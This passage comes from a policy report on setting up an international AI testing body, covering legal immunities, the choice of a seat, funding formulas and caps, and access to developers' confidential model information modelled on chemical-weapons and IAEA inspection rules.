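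Roberts answered that founders who want more immunity can write it into an organization's charter. He also pointed out that a lawsuit must concern commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The villagers in *Jam* later lost on that requirement. The lower courts found that their case was about what had happened at the plant in India and dismissed it again, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to review that dismissal.

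An AI testing body might be easier to sue. In the nerve agent example, a simple libel claim would probably fail in an American court, because the 1976 statute excludes libel from its general exception for injuries. The company would have a better chance suing for breach of contract if the testers had agreed to use a certain method or keep certain details secret. American courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, and a contract to test software resembles one a private consultancy might sign. The connection to the United States would be easy to show, because the engineers, the servers and the company are all in California.

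The UN has kept its full immunity because the 1946 convention grants it separately. An AI body outside the UN could get similar protection if the United States joined a founding treaty with a broad immunity clause and gave that clause effect in American law. If the United States stayed out, the body generally couldn't even be designated under the 1945 statute. It should then put an arbitration clause in every contract with an American developer, so that disputes over the tests go to arbitrators both sides have accepted.

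### Three organizations with gaps in their protection

The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began in Geneva in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law. To start quickly, it bought administrative services from the World Health Organization (WHO), also in Geneva. The WHO employed the fund's staff, who therefore had the WHO's immunities and tax exemptions. In return, the fund had to follow the WHO's rules on hiring and purchasing, which suited a large UN agency better than a new fund trying to move fast. The staff also reported to the fund's director even though their contracts were with the WHO.

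Switzerland gave the Global Fund its own legal status in a headquarters agreement in 2004, and the United States designated it as an organization entitled to immunities in 2006. The fund left its arrangement with the WHO at the start of 2009, seven years after it opened. It still lacked general immunity in most of the countries where it spent its money, and it began asking them to sign a separate immunities agreement. This matters most for staff who investigate stolen grants, because the people they investigate may have influence over the local police.

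The Green Climate Fund has a public mandate but no automatic immunities in the countries where it works. The parties to the UN climate convention decided to create it in 2010, but UNCITRAL's survey lists it outside the UN system, and the 1946 convention on UN privileges and immunities doesn't cover it. South Korea, its host, gave it legal personality and immunities in an agreement that took effect in 2013. Elsewhere the fund has to negotiate with each government separately, and a decade later it had agreements with only a minority of the countries where it finances projects.

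This has taken the fund years of legal work. In countries where it has no agreement, its staff can't count on protection when they visit a project, and a local court could order them to testify or hand over files. A government that wants a grant has some reason to sign, but insisting too strongly would delay the projects the fund exists to finance.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states and no founding treaty. It grew out of a diplomatic conference whose 1975 declaration was not legally binding. In 1993 the participating states recommended that each of them grant the OSCE legal capacity and immunities under national law, but they granted these unevenly. By 2007 they had drafted a convention to fix this. Russia and some other states refused to adopt it without a formal charter, which the United States did not want, and the convention never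 opened for signature.

The OSCE therefore has to arrange immunities anew for each mission it sends. On 21 March 2014 it decided to send monitors to Ukraine, and the first arrived within days. The memorandum on their immunities followed in mid-April, and Ukraine's parliament ratified it only at the end of May. By then, armed groups in the east were already holding some of the monitors captive.

Better legal agreements would not have prevented those kidnappings. They didn't help in 2022 either, when Russian-backed authorities in eastern Ukraine detained Ukrainian members of the mission and a court in Luhansk sentenced two of them to thirteen years for treason. The OSCE insisted that they had immunity. A founding treaty might have strengthened its legal case, but it couldn't have made the people holding them comply. The weeks without a ratified agreement are better evidence of the problems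 caused by lacking a founding treaty.

An AI body that works mainly in one city can use the Global Fund's early arrangement, in which a host extends its own legal protections to the body. That would not be enough for an inspectorate, which would have to work wherever the data centers are. Its founding treaty should require every member to protect inspectors from the day that member joins.

### Choosing a seat

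UNCITRAL's search for the Advisory Centre's headquarters shows how to run such a competition, and where it can go wrong. The first step is to agree on what matters. UNCITRAL's *The location of the headquarters of the Advisory Centre and regional offices* began with eight factors. Delegates dropped one, the number of investment disputes in each region, and merged another into the rest, which left six:

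- support from the host government, in money, premises and law;
- a stable environment;
- accessibility and affordability;
- the geographic distribution of international organizations;
- attractiveness to qualified staff;
- cooperation with other organizations nearby.

The next step is to ask every bidder for the same information. UNCITRAL asked for figures for several years of support, including any limits, and a time frame for the host country agreement. It also asked about currency, flights from the poorest countries' capitals, visas, cybersecurity, and the local supply of experts. The eight bidders (Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, France, Ghana, Morocco and Thailand) then presented their bids in Paris.

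Four of the bids show how much the offers varied:

| Bidder | Money and premises | Immunities |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $5 million over five years, plus about $300,000 a year for rent | A 2018 statute provides the legal basis |
| Armenia | About $422,000 in set-up costs, plus rent and early operations until the center has a budget | Parliament must ratify an agreement, with no date promised |
| Ghana | Free furnished offices and a house for the director | UN-standard immunities and a quick agreement promised |
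| France, for a regional office only | Possible help with set-up costs and with rent of €95,000 to €130,000 a year | The government can grant them by decree before an agreement is in force |

*Thailand's Written Submission to Host the Headquarters of the Advisory Centre* reports that the cabinet had already approved the money. Spread evenly, the seed money and rent would be $1.3 million a year, almost 30 percent of the center's expected budget of $4.5 million. That is generous, but a center that depends on its host for so much of its income may find it harder to disagree with the host.

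Granting immunities quickly can matter as much as offering money. The main legal attraction of *France's Proposal to Host a Regional Office of the Advisory Centre* (2025) is a 2022 ordinance that lets ministers protect a new organization while parliament is still considering the host country agreement. The offer wasn't binding, however. Armenia's *Proposal for Hosting the Advisory Center on International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2025) acknowledged that nobody could say when negotiations would finish. It also advertised an average hourly wage of $2.85, which would help little in hiring the lawyers the center most needs and even less in hiring machine learning engineers. The *Written Submission of the Republic of Ghana in Support of Her Bid* gave more detail about the building, including the size of its gym, than about the immunities.

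Founders then need a way to choose a host. UNCITRAL had no way to choose between Thailand and Morocco, the last two contenders for the headquarters, because it sought consensus and never agreed how much weight each factor should carry.

One attempted compromise was to give the other bidders regional offices. France and Thailand had already backed each other's bids on this basis. In May 2026, UNCITRAL circulated a proposal from one candidate, supported by another, that would have required offices across all five UN regional groups, in places chosen from the 2025 bids. Regional offices make losing easier to accept, but each would need its own host country agreement, and a center this small can't afford many. An AI body with one expensive computing cluster would gain even less from them.

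Founders could avoid the deadlock by publishing the weight of each selection criterion before anyone bids and agreeing that, if there is no consensus by a set date, members will vote in rounds and drop the bidder with the fewest votes each time. They should also keep two bidders under consideration until one has signed a draft host country agreement, since a government that has already been chosen has less reason to offer generous terms.

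The Advisory Centre's draft also lets its governing committee move the headquarters if exceptional circumstances make the location unsuitable. An AI body should adopt the same clause. The clause is more credible if the body can copy its data elsewhere and end its lease, because a host may not take it seriously if it knows the body can't leave.

### The host's power over visas, data, computing and exports

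A host can obstruct a body without violating its premises, most simply by refusing visas. In 1988 the General Assembly moved part of its session from New York to Geneva after the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, although the UN's headquarters agreement is supposed to guarantee access. In 2026 the International Criminal Court's member states moved their annual assembly, planned for New York, to The Hague because of American visa restrictions on some delegations and sanctions on court officials, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). An AI body with both American and Chinese staff should ask its host to issue visas within a fixed number of days, and its members should agree in advance on a backup meeting place.

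Immunities granted by a host country don't oblige a bank or a software company to keep serving someone under another country's sanctions. The Netherlands hosts the International Criminal Court and has granted it broad immunities, but the United States has still sanctioned its officials. In August 2026 the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to the IBA (2026), a lawyers' association that condemned the move. In 2025 the court's prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A testing body that keeps its logs with one American cloud provider would risk losing access to them in the same way.

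The traditional idea of an archive is also too narrow for an AI body. The host country agreement should state that inviolability covers data on rented servers, backups and encryption keys. Estonia and Luxembourg set a useful precedent in 2017 by agreeing that Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data center would have protection similar to an embassy's. The body would need such an agreement with every country where it stores sensitive data. Protecting companies' secrets from the body's own members is a separate problem.

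A body with its own computing cluster also needs a reliable supply of electricity, permission to build, and duty-free import of chips from its host. If the seat is outside the United States, the body may also need American export licenses for the chips. Founders should get these licenses before they choose the city, because the host can't promise what another government must approve.

Export law can limit what some staff may see, even within one office. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer from China might therefore be unable to read a file that her American colleague can, and immunity from lawsuits would not change this. A host that wants an international testing body should promise a standing license for the body's staff, or say during the bidding that it won't grant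 one.

### Immunity and accountability

Immunity also protects an organization that has done serious harm. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed about ten thousand people. The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims, but in 2013 the UN refused to consider those of the victims. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit, holding that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had met that obligation. The UN apologized in 2016 and announced a $400 million plan, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

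An AI body is unlikely to cause harm on that scale, but a careless test could ruin a small company. The company in the nerve agent example might be right that the testers made a mistake, and full immunity would leave it unable to challenge them in court. The immunity would also be one-sided, since the company could be sued for its reply to the body's criticism, while the body could not be sued for the criticism itself. A similar concern came up about the Advisory Centre in Paris, where the center's staff might have immunity in a dispute while the other party's representatives did not.

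The usual remedy is waiver. The Advisory Centre's draft lets the center give up its own or its staff's immunity in a particular case. Under the 1946 convention, the Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The weakness is that the organization itself decides whether to waive immunity. An AI body could give that decision to a small independent panel, at least when the claim concerns the director or a published finding.

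Employees usually can't sue an immune employer for unfair dismissal, so they need a different remedy. The International Labour Organization runs a tribunal that hears such cases for dozens of other organizations, and a new AI body could ask to join. Joining would also help protect the body's immunity, because judges have a reason to set immunity aside when employees have no other way to bring a claim. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the European Space Agency's immunity from a lawsuit by contract workers in Germany, partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to pursue their claim.

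Outsiders need an effective claims procedure. When the Indian villagers sued the International Finance Corporation, it had an internal watchdog that had criticized its supervision of the plant. But the watchdog could not order compensation, which helps explain why the villagers went to court. The members of a claims panel must also be independent. Sumukan, a London software company, had a dispute with the Commonwealth Secretariat, an organization with immunity under British law, over who owned some software. The secretariat's internal tribunal ruled against the company in 2005. A High Court judge thought the tribunal's reasoning "open to serious doubt" but had no power to intervene. The Court of Appeal later found defects in the appointment of an arbitrator.

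A testing body can do much to resolve disputes with developers before it publishes a report. It could show the developer its method and result, allow two weeks for a reply, and have a second team rerun any disputed test. After publication, the developer could take its complaint to outside arbitrators, who could order a correction and compensation up to a fixed limit. The arbitrators should not be able to block a report in advance, because a developer could then delay a warning by disputing it. The body would need insurance or a reserve to pay awards, and its members would have to agree to fund it.

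## Paying for the body without giving funders control

Immunities protect a body from courts and police, but not from a government or company that threatens to stop paying. Founders have to decide whose influence they can accept, and how soon they need the money.

### Sources of money

| Source | Who gains influence | How soon money arrives | If the largest payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | All members, by voting on the budget; large payers, by paying late | Once the body exists and has a budget | Other members pay more or the budget shrinks, but old debts remain |
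| Voluntary money without conditions | The largest donors | Within months | Income falls at once |
| Earmarked money | The donor to each project | Within months | Its projects end |
| Fees | Customers | Once the body has a service to sell | Income falls, sharply if there are few customers |
| Host-state support | The host | Often before the body opens | The body may also need new premises |
| Company money | The companies | Quickly for gifts, slowly for a compulsory levy | Gifts stop, but a levy continues while the company remains liable |
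| Endowment | The original donors, mostly at the start | After a large fundraising effort | Little changes, because the body already has the money |

The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) explains that a state accepts assessed contributions as a legal obligation when it joins. Voluntary donors can reconsider their funding every year. UNCITRAL's survey of UN entities found that dependence on voluntary money significantly affects their ability to plan long-term work. An AI testing body that depended on it would find it harder to hire engineers for more than a year or reserve computing power in advance.

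Earmarks give a donor more control. Suppose a government offers $5 million that the body may spend only on testing a rival country's models. The tests may be sound, but the body's engineers will spend the year on one donor's priorities, which the other members never voted on.

Fees can make an organization less dependent on governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets most of its income from people and companies that register patents and trademarks. But a body that tests frontier models would have only a few customers, compared with WIPO's many thousands, so losing one could cost it a large part of its income.

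An endowment gives the most independence but needs the most money at the start. Japan pledged $100 million in the 1970s to endow the United Nations University. At a spending rate of 4 percent a year, a body with a $30 million annual budget would need a $750 million endowment. It should avoid investing that money in the companies it tests.

### Research on funding rules and independence

The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an organization. Members decide together how to spend the money when they must pay and can't restrict its use. But if donors can earmark their contributions, each one in effect makes a private contract with the secretariat, and the other members' votes matter much less.

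*Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how the UN moved from compulsory contributions toward voluntary and earmarked ones. Small rule changes, adopted for limited purposes, later let donors bypass the governing bodies. The book is good evidence of how control shifts, but it doesn't measure whether the organizations then did worse work.

Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared the performance of about fifty international organizations, scored partly from donor governments' official evaluations. Organizations with more independence from states in practice tended to perform better, while independence in their formal rules was a poor guide. Lall traced practical independence to partnerships with groups outside government and to technically complex work, which states find harder to control.

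Lall also compared the UN's food organizations and found that the Food and Agriculture Organization, which collects compulsory ("assessed") contributions, performed worse than the World Food Programme, which depends on voluntary ones. Compulsory contributions therefore don't guarantee independence or good work. Lall's data have limits, because governments may interfere less with an organization that already performs well, and the donors who supplied the scores have their own interests. But his findings suggest that a testing body should build close ties with universities and national institutes and also choose its funding rules carefully.

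### The Advisory Centre's formula

The planned Advisory Centre for investment disputes has a notional budget of $4.5 million. Under the draft that UNCITRAL circulated in February 2026, each member's share starts from its rate on the UN's own scale, which reflects ability to pay. If *r* is a member's UN rate and *R* is the sum of all members' rates, its share of the budget is *r*/*R*, up to a cap:

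| Group | Cap | Most a member can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 1% | $45,000 |
| Other states with a UN rate up to 0.02% | 2.5% | $112,500 |
| Above 0.02% and up to 0.2% | 5% | $225,000 |
| Above 0.2% and up to 1% | 7.5% | $337,500 |
| Above 1% | 10% | $450,000 |

The recommended entry-into-force clause requires twenty ratifications, including five from least developed countries, and members whose caps add up to at least 100 percent. Five least developed countries, eight states from the top group and two from the next reach exactly that figure:

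(5 × 1) + (8 × 10) + (2 × 7.5) = 100

That makes fifteen states, so any five others complete the count. By contrast, five least developed countries and fifteen states with 5 percent caps reach only 80 percent:

(5 × 1) + (15 × 5) = 80

They would have twenty ratifications but no organization, and would need four more states like the fifteen. Delegates declined to count voluntary pledges toward the financial condition because such money is too uncertain.

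The clause has a weakness, because it adds up the most that members could owe, which may be more than they will owe. Here is an example with twenty members and invented but realistic UN rates, which add up to 25 percent:

| Members | UN rate of each | Share before the cap | Share after the cap | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 top-group state | 6% | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 top-group states | 4% | 16% | 10% | 20% |
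| 1 top-group state | 3% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 top-group states | 2% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 top-group states | 1.5% | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| 2 states from the next group | 0.45% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 10 least developed countries | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The caps add up to 105 percent, so the treaty could take effect. But the members would owe only 72 percent of the budget, leaving the center $1.26 million short. The February draft has no rule for dividing the shortfall.

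Delegates had considered a model that avoids this. Each member would take on a fixed number of units, from 1 for a least developed country to 10 for a top-group state, and the whole budwould be divided by the total number of units. The twenty members above would have 105 units in total, at about $42,900 per unit. This would cover the full budget, but each least developed country would owe about $42,900, compared with $1,800 under the caps. Some delegates liked the certainty of fixed units, while others objected to the burden on poorer countries, and most preferred the caps.

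A compromise would keep the caps but divide any shortfall among members still below their caps. In the example, each least developed country would then owe 0.5 percent, or $22,500. Founders could also keep the treaty from taking effect until members' expected contributions, rather than their caps, cover the budget. ICLRC's observers reported that UNCITRAL settled on an approach to contributions in July 2026.

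The caps do limit the damage from a departure. A member can leave on thirty days' notice, but it still owes its remaining contribution and gets no refund. If the largest payer in the example left, the formula would raise the others' shares, and income would fall only from 72 percent of the budget to about 71. A majority also couldn't easily shift the costs onto a minority, because changing the formula without consensus requires approval by four fifths of the members voting in each of the five groups.

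### The same caps for an AI testing body

A testing body would need a larger budget. UNCITRAL estimates that three UN posts, two professional and one administrative, would cost about $400,000 a year, or an average of $133,000 each. Machine learning engineers cost more, so suppose the body employs sixty people at an average of $250,000, including benefits. Suppose it also rents 500 advanced chips all year at $2.50 per chip per hour:

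- staff: 60 × $250,000 = $15 million;
- computing: 500 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = about $11 million;
- premises, security, travel and legal work: $4 million.

The total is about $30 million a year, well within the range of what governments have spent on national efforts. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute.

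Under the Advisory Centre's caps, a top-group state would owe at most $3 million and a least developed country at most $300,000. With the twenty members in the example, the body would be $8.4 million short. It would probably cut its computing budget first, by about three quarters, because it has promised its staff salaries.

The 10 percent cap would stop the United States or China from crippling the body by leaving, but it would also keep either country from paying for a rapid expansion. The Advisory Centre's draft lets members pay more than their share. An AI body could accept extra money if donors don't earmark it and no government supplies more than, say, 15 percent of total income. A body that needs a much larger computing cluster might have to accept a higher limit, because few governments could pay for such a cluster.

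### The UN's cash shortage

A legal duty to pay doesn't ensure that money arrives. The United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The American government paid nothing to the UN in 2025 and demanded sweeping reforms in return for its support, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). It paid $160 million in February 2026, and another $725 million toward the regular budget in September.

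Even after that payment, the United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping on 30 September 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports. An Indian diplomat told the General Assembly's budget committee in October that all members together owed the regular budget $1.46 billion (The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)). The United States therefore owed roughly nine tenths of the regular budget debt.

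Part of the problem is older than the current administration. The United States has long paid some contributions up to a year late. Congress has also capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 percent since 1994. The UN currently assesses that share at 26.15 percent, so debts build up even when Congress pays the full amount the cap allows.

The UN's own rules made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than it had budgeted for a period, it had to credit the difference to its members, including those that hadn't paid. So when late payments forced it to cancel work, it had to give back money it had never received. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this practice for four years, so that the UN returns only money it actually has. UN controller Chandramouli Ramanathan said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the UN would otherwise have had to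 return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. He also warned that cash for that budget would run out by the end of August unless more money came in.

By then the UN had cut its spending. It borrowed a record $607 million from its reserves in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). Its 2026 budget was $3.45 billion, with about 15 percent less in resources and almost 19 percent fewer posts, IISD reports. The Secretary-General proposed cutting a further $40.8 million for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

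The UN's only penalty for not paying is that a member owing at least two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly finds that it couldn't pay. In August, experts warned that the United States would have to pay more to keep its vote in January, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. The rule gives a large payer a reason to pay something but lets it stay years behind. An AI body should suspend votes sooner, perhaps after one year. It should also hold a reserve worth at least six months of spending and keep unspent money until the reserve is full.

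### American withdrawals from international organizations

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, which it did in January 2026. On 4 February 2025, he ordered it to withdraw from the UN Human Rights Council and called for a review of its membership in all international organizations. The United States also announced that it would leave UNESCO in December 2026 and ended all funding to the UN Population Fund, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*.

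On 7 January 2026 Trump told agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 more organizations, 31 of them UN entities. The official reason was that they operated "contrary to U.S. national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty."

Every main kind of international body was exposed:

| Legal form | Example | What protection the form gave |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agency | WHO | A year's notice and a claim to unpaid contributions |
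| UN entity with voluntary funding | UN Women | None, since donors owe nothing in advance |
| Related organization | The UN climate convention's secretariat | The treaty's notice period |
| Treaty organization outside the UN | IRENA | The treaty's rules on withdrawal |
| Panel without a founding treaty | IPCC | None |
| Informal club | Freedom Online Coalition | None |

A treaty can delay a member's departure and keep it liable for unpaid dues, but it can't replace the funding lost when the member leaves. After the United States announced that it would leave the WHO, the other members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20 percent. The WHO still had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

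An organization's subject seems to have mattered more than its legal form. Many of the organizations on the January list dealt with climate, development or equality, while the United States stayed in eleven specialized agencies. Founders of an AI body therefore can't protect its income just by establishing it by treaty. A network of national institutes is the least exposed financially because each member pays its own staff, but if a member left, the others would lose access to its testers and computing power.

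### Money from AI companies

Developers create many of the risks that an AI body would study, and they have the money to pay for the work. It also seems fairer to charge them than taxpayers in countries without an AI industry. But a body that depends on a company's money has a reason to judge that company's models leniently.

The conflict is worst when a company can choose its own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. AI developers could do the same if several testing bodies competed for their fees.

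A compulsory fee is safer, but its terms still matter. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the agency has accepted deadlines in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, and the study can't show that industry money itself biased any decision. But it does suggest that a testing body shouldn't promise developers a quick result in return for their fees.

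An intermediary can reduce donors' influence over recipients. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent AI safety research, to be administered by a nonprofit. An administrator can keep companies from choosing which researchers get money, but it can't make them give again after an embarrassing finding.

AI companies can also make the body dependent on them without giving cash. A developer might offer free use of its models, or a cloud company that builds its own models might donate computing time. Either gift could save a testing body millions of dollars and be hard to replace halfway through a test. The body should publish the market value of such gifts and count them toward any limit on company funding. It should also have enough computing power of its own to finish a test if a donor withdraws.

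The Advisory Centre's draft allows gifts, in cash or in kind, only if they fit its objectives, appear in its annual report and create no conflict of interest. These conditions are more specific than WAICO's clause on outside money. An AI testing body that applied them strictly would have to refuse most gifts from developers whose models it might test. Those developers might still be allowed to pay for work less connected to the test results, such as training for officials from poorer countries.

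The best precedent for taking industry money on a large scale is the international fund that compensates victims of tanker oil spills. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute in proportion to the amount they receive, and member governments run the fund. A company that dislikes a decision can't withhold its payment. An AI treaty could similarly charge developers according to the computing power they use for training or their revenue from advanced models.

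Such a levy would apply only to companies in member states, and it would depend on governments to report who owes what. Some members of the oil fund have failed to submit their reports. Computing power would be harder to check than a tanker delivery, because a developer can spread training across several countries. Revenue is easier to audit, but a levy based on it would miss a company that uses a powerful model only internally.

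## Getting access to companies' confidential model information

Money and immunities let a body hire testers, but the testers also need access to what they test, and developers keep much of it secret. A treaty alone doesn't provide this access, because it binds the states that join it and not the companies inside them. An international body can get a company's information in three ways: a member state can pass a law that makes developers hand it over, the body can sign a contract with the developer, or a national institute that already has the information can pass it on.

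A law can compel even an unwilling developer to share information, but only in a state that has joined the treaty and passed such a law. A contract is much quicker to arrange but depends on the developer's goodwill. Getting the information through a national institute saves the developer from dealing with another tester, but the institute can share only what its country's law and its agreement with the developer allow.

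### Levels of access

Different jobs need very different amounts of information:

| Level | What the body sees | Jobs that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Research papers, safety policies and the test reports that developers release with a model | Scientific assessment, most standard setting |
| Internal test results | Scores, methods, records of the model's answers, incident reports | Assessing the newest risks, writing standards for tests |
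| Unreleased models through an API | Answers to the body's own prompts, ideally with some safeguards turned off | Testing before release |
| Weights and architecture | The model's internal workings, and how it behaves after retraining | Research into mechanisms, some tests of safeguards |
| Computing records | Which chips ran, when, and for how long | Verifying limits on training |

Belfield expects that independent tests will need controlled access to the model, and perhaps to its weights. But a body shouldn't ask for weights when API access would be enough, since each further level of access gives the developer another reason to refuse.

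Verifying limits on training may require less confidential information than one would think. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

### How chemical weapons inspectors handle company secrets

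Concerns about company secrets can prevent verification. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The Chemical Weapons Convention overcame this problem, and its inspectors regularly visit private factories. Its rules are the most detailed precedent for an AI body.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague needs no legal power over companies, because they report to their own governments. For example, under the U.S. Code, a Texas factory that makes a pesticide ingredient with a possible use in nerve agents must keep records on the chemical and report to a government office called the US National Authority. Britain does the same through its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, according to guidance from its energy department, DESNZ. Each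 government turns the reports into a yearly declaration to the OPCW, and inspectors later check the declaration on site.

The next step is to decide how secret each item is. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels, shown here with possible equivalents for AI:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on inspections | A list of the tests a developer ran |
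| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production methods, inspection reports | Test methods and detailed scores |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, customer lists | Training details, model answers that describe a weapon |

The government that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level, so the Texas company has to persuade the US government, not the OPCW. If a document arrives without a level, the OPCW's Director-General assigns a provisional one and asks the government to confirm it. A government may not use a confidentiality level to hide a violation.

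Classification doesn't keep everything from other governments. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organization to routinely give members the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including one another's yearly declarations. An American AI developer would probably object if its declarations went to the Chinese government in the same way.

Inspectors follow a procedure called managed access when they reach a sensitive site. The fullest version applies to challenge inspections, which one state can request if it suspects another of cheating. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists what the inspected state may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether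 a banned chemical is present. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their suspicion another way, such as by letting them look in from the doorway.

Several of these methods would work for AI. Instead of reporting everything in a sample, a test could report only whether a model passed a danger threshold. Inspectors of a large chemical site can also agree to see only some of the buildings, provided that they choose which ones. AI inspectors could choose training runs from a developer's list. If the list has *N* runs, of which *h* broke the rules, and the inspectors examine *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

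1 − C(*N* − *h*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 200 runs and 20 inspected, the chance is 10 percent if one run broke the rules, 41 percent if five did and 89 percent if twenty did. So the method is good at catching habitual cheating and poor at catching a single forbidden run. It also can't catch a run that the developer left off the list, which is why inspectors would need computing records too.

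In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work between hostile governments. Routine inspections provide better evidence. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals usually have a site agreement that lists which areas, records and samples the inspectors may see, while other plants generally have one only if they ask for it. The most sensitive papers can stay in a locked cabinet at the factory, where inspectors read them during a visit. If inspectors learn a secret that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, they may not write it down.

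Each OPCW job description states what confidential information its holder may see. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about its territory. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, which would be a long time in AI, where most secrets lose value quickly. A machine learning engineer might refuse a job that kept her from working for any developer afterward, so an AI body should restrict what she can reveal and perhaps impose a short waiting period before she joins a competitor of a company she tested.

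If a member alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate. He can discipline current staff, and he can bar former staff from future jobs and cut some of their benefits. In a serious case, he can waive an employee's immunity so that a national court can try her. But the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff.

A Confidentiality Commission of twenty people, four from each of five regions, handles disputes between a member and the organization over leaks. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding ruling only when two governments in a dispute both agree to one in advance. A company can't bring a case, so the Texas factory would have to rely on the American government to take up its complaint.

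### Limits in American law

When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it added limits on inspections. Each inspection needs the US National Authority's permission, and an FBI agent normally accompanies the team. Under the U.S. Code, the owner can withhold consent, and an agreement for the site can't take that right away. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one if the government's affidavit meets the conditions in *22 USC 6725*. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, so another country's suspicion might not be enough.

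Other limits would cause more trouble for AI. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors can't see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. Much of what an AI inspector wants would count as research data, so an AI treaty would have to name the kinds it covers. The Code also bars samples from leaving the United States for analysis. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, a body based in Geneva couldn't take copies of its test logs back there and would need a secure office in America.

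The president can also reject any individual inspector, and no court can review the decision. He can even deny an inspection if he decides it may threaten national security. The convention gives a state no such right, and any other member could copy the exception. An AI treaty would be especially vulnerable to such exceptions, because governments already regard the most advanced models as a matter of national security.

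The same law gives companies a remedy that the convention lacks. If an OPCW inspector steals or reveals a trade secret, the company can sue the American government for compensation under the U.S. Code. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy. In court, it must present enough evidence to suggest that the inspector took or revealed the secret without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim. The government can't plead sovereign immunity. If it loses, it must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years and try to recover the money.

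An AI treaty should require every member to offer a similar remedy, because a developer is more likely to trust a court at home than an organization abroad that has legal immunity. But a leaked training method for a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars, and a finance ministry might refuse to insure against such claims unless they were capped.

In the United States, *22 USC 6744* also protects company secrets from freedom-of-information requests, but officials must still pass them to the OPCW as the convention requires. An institute in an AI network would need the same secrecy at home and permission to share abroad.

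### The IAEA's rules and the problem of copying

The IAEA shares less with its members than the OPCW does. Its Statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets. Its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons also bars it from passing what it learns to other governments, except for specific information the Board of Governors needs and summaries the states concerned agree to publish. A government can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. Since 1997, the agency's stronger inspection rules have also allowed managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still do the work needed to rule out hidden nuclear activities.

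This is probably the better model for AI, because American and Chinese developers are unlikely to accept rules that send their secrets to each other's governments. But members have to take the inspectors' conclusions largely on trust, since a government that suspects a rival of cheating can't examine the evidence itself.

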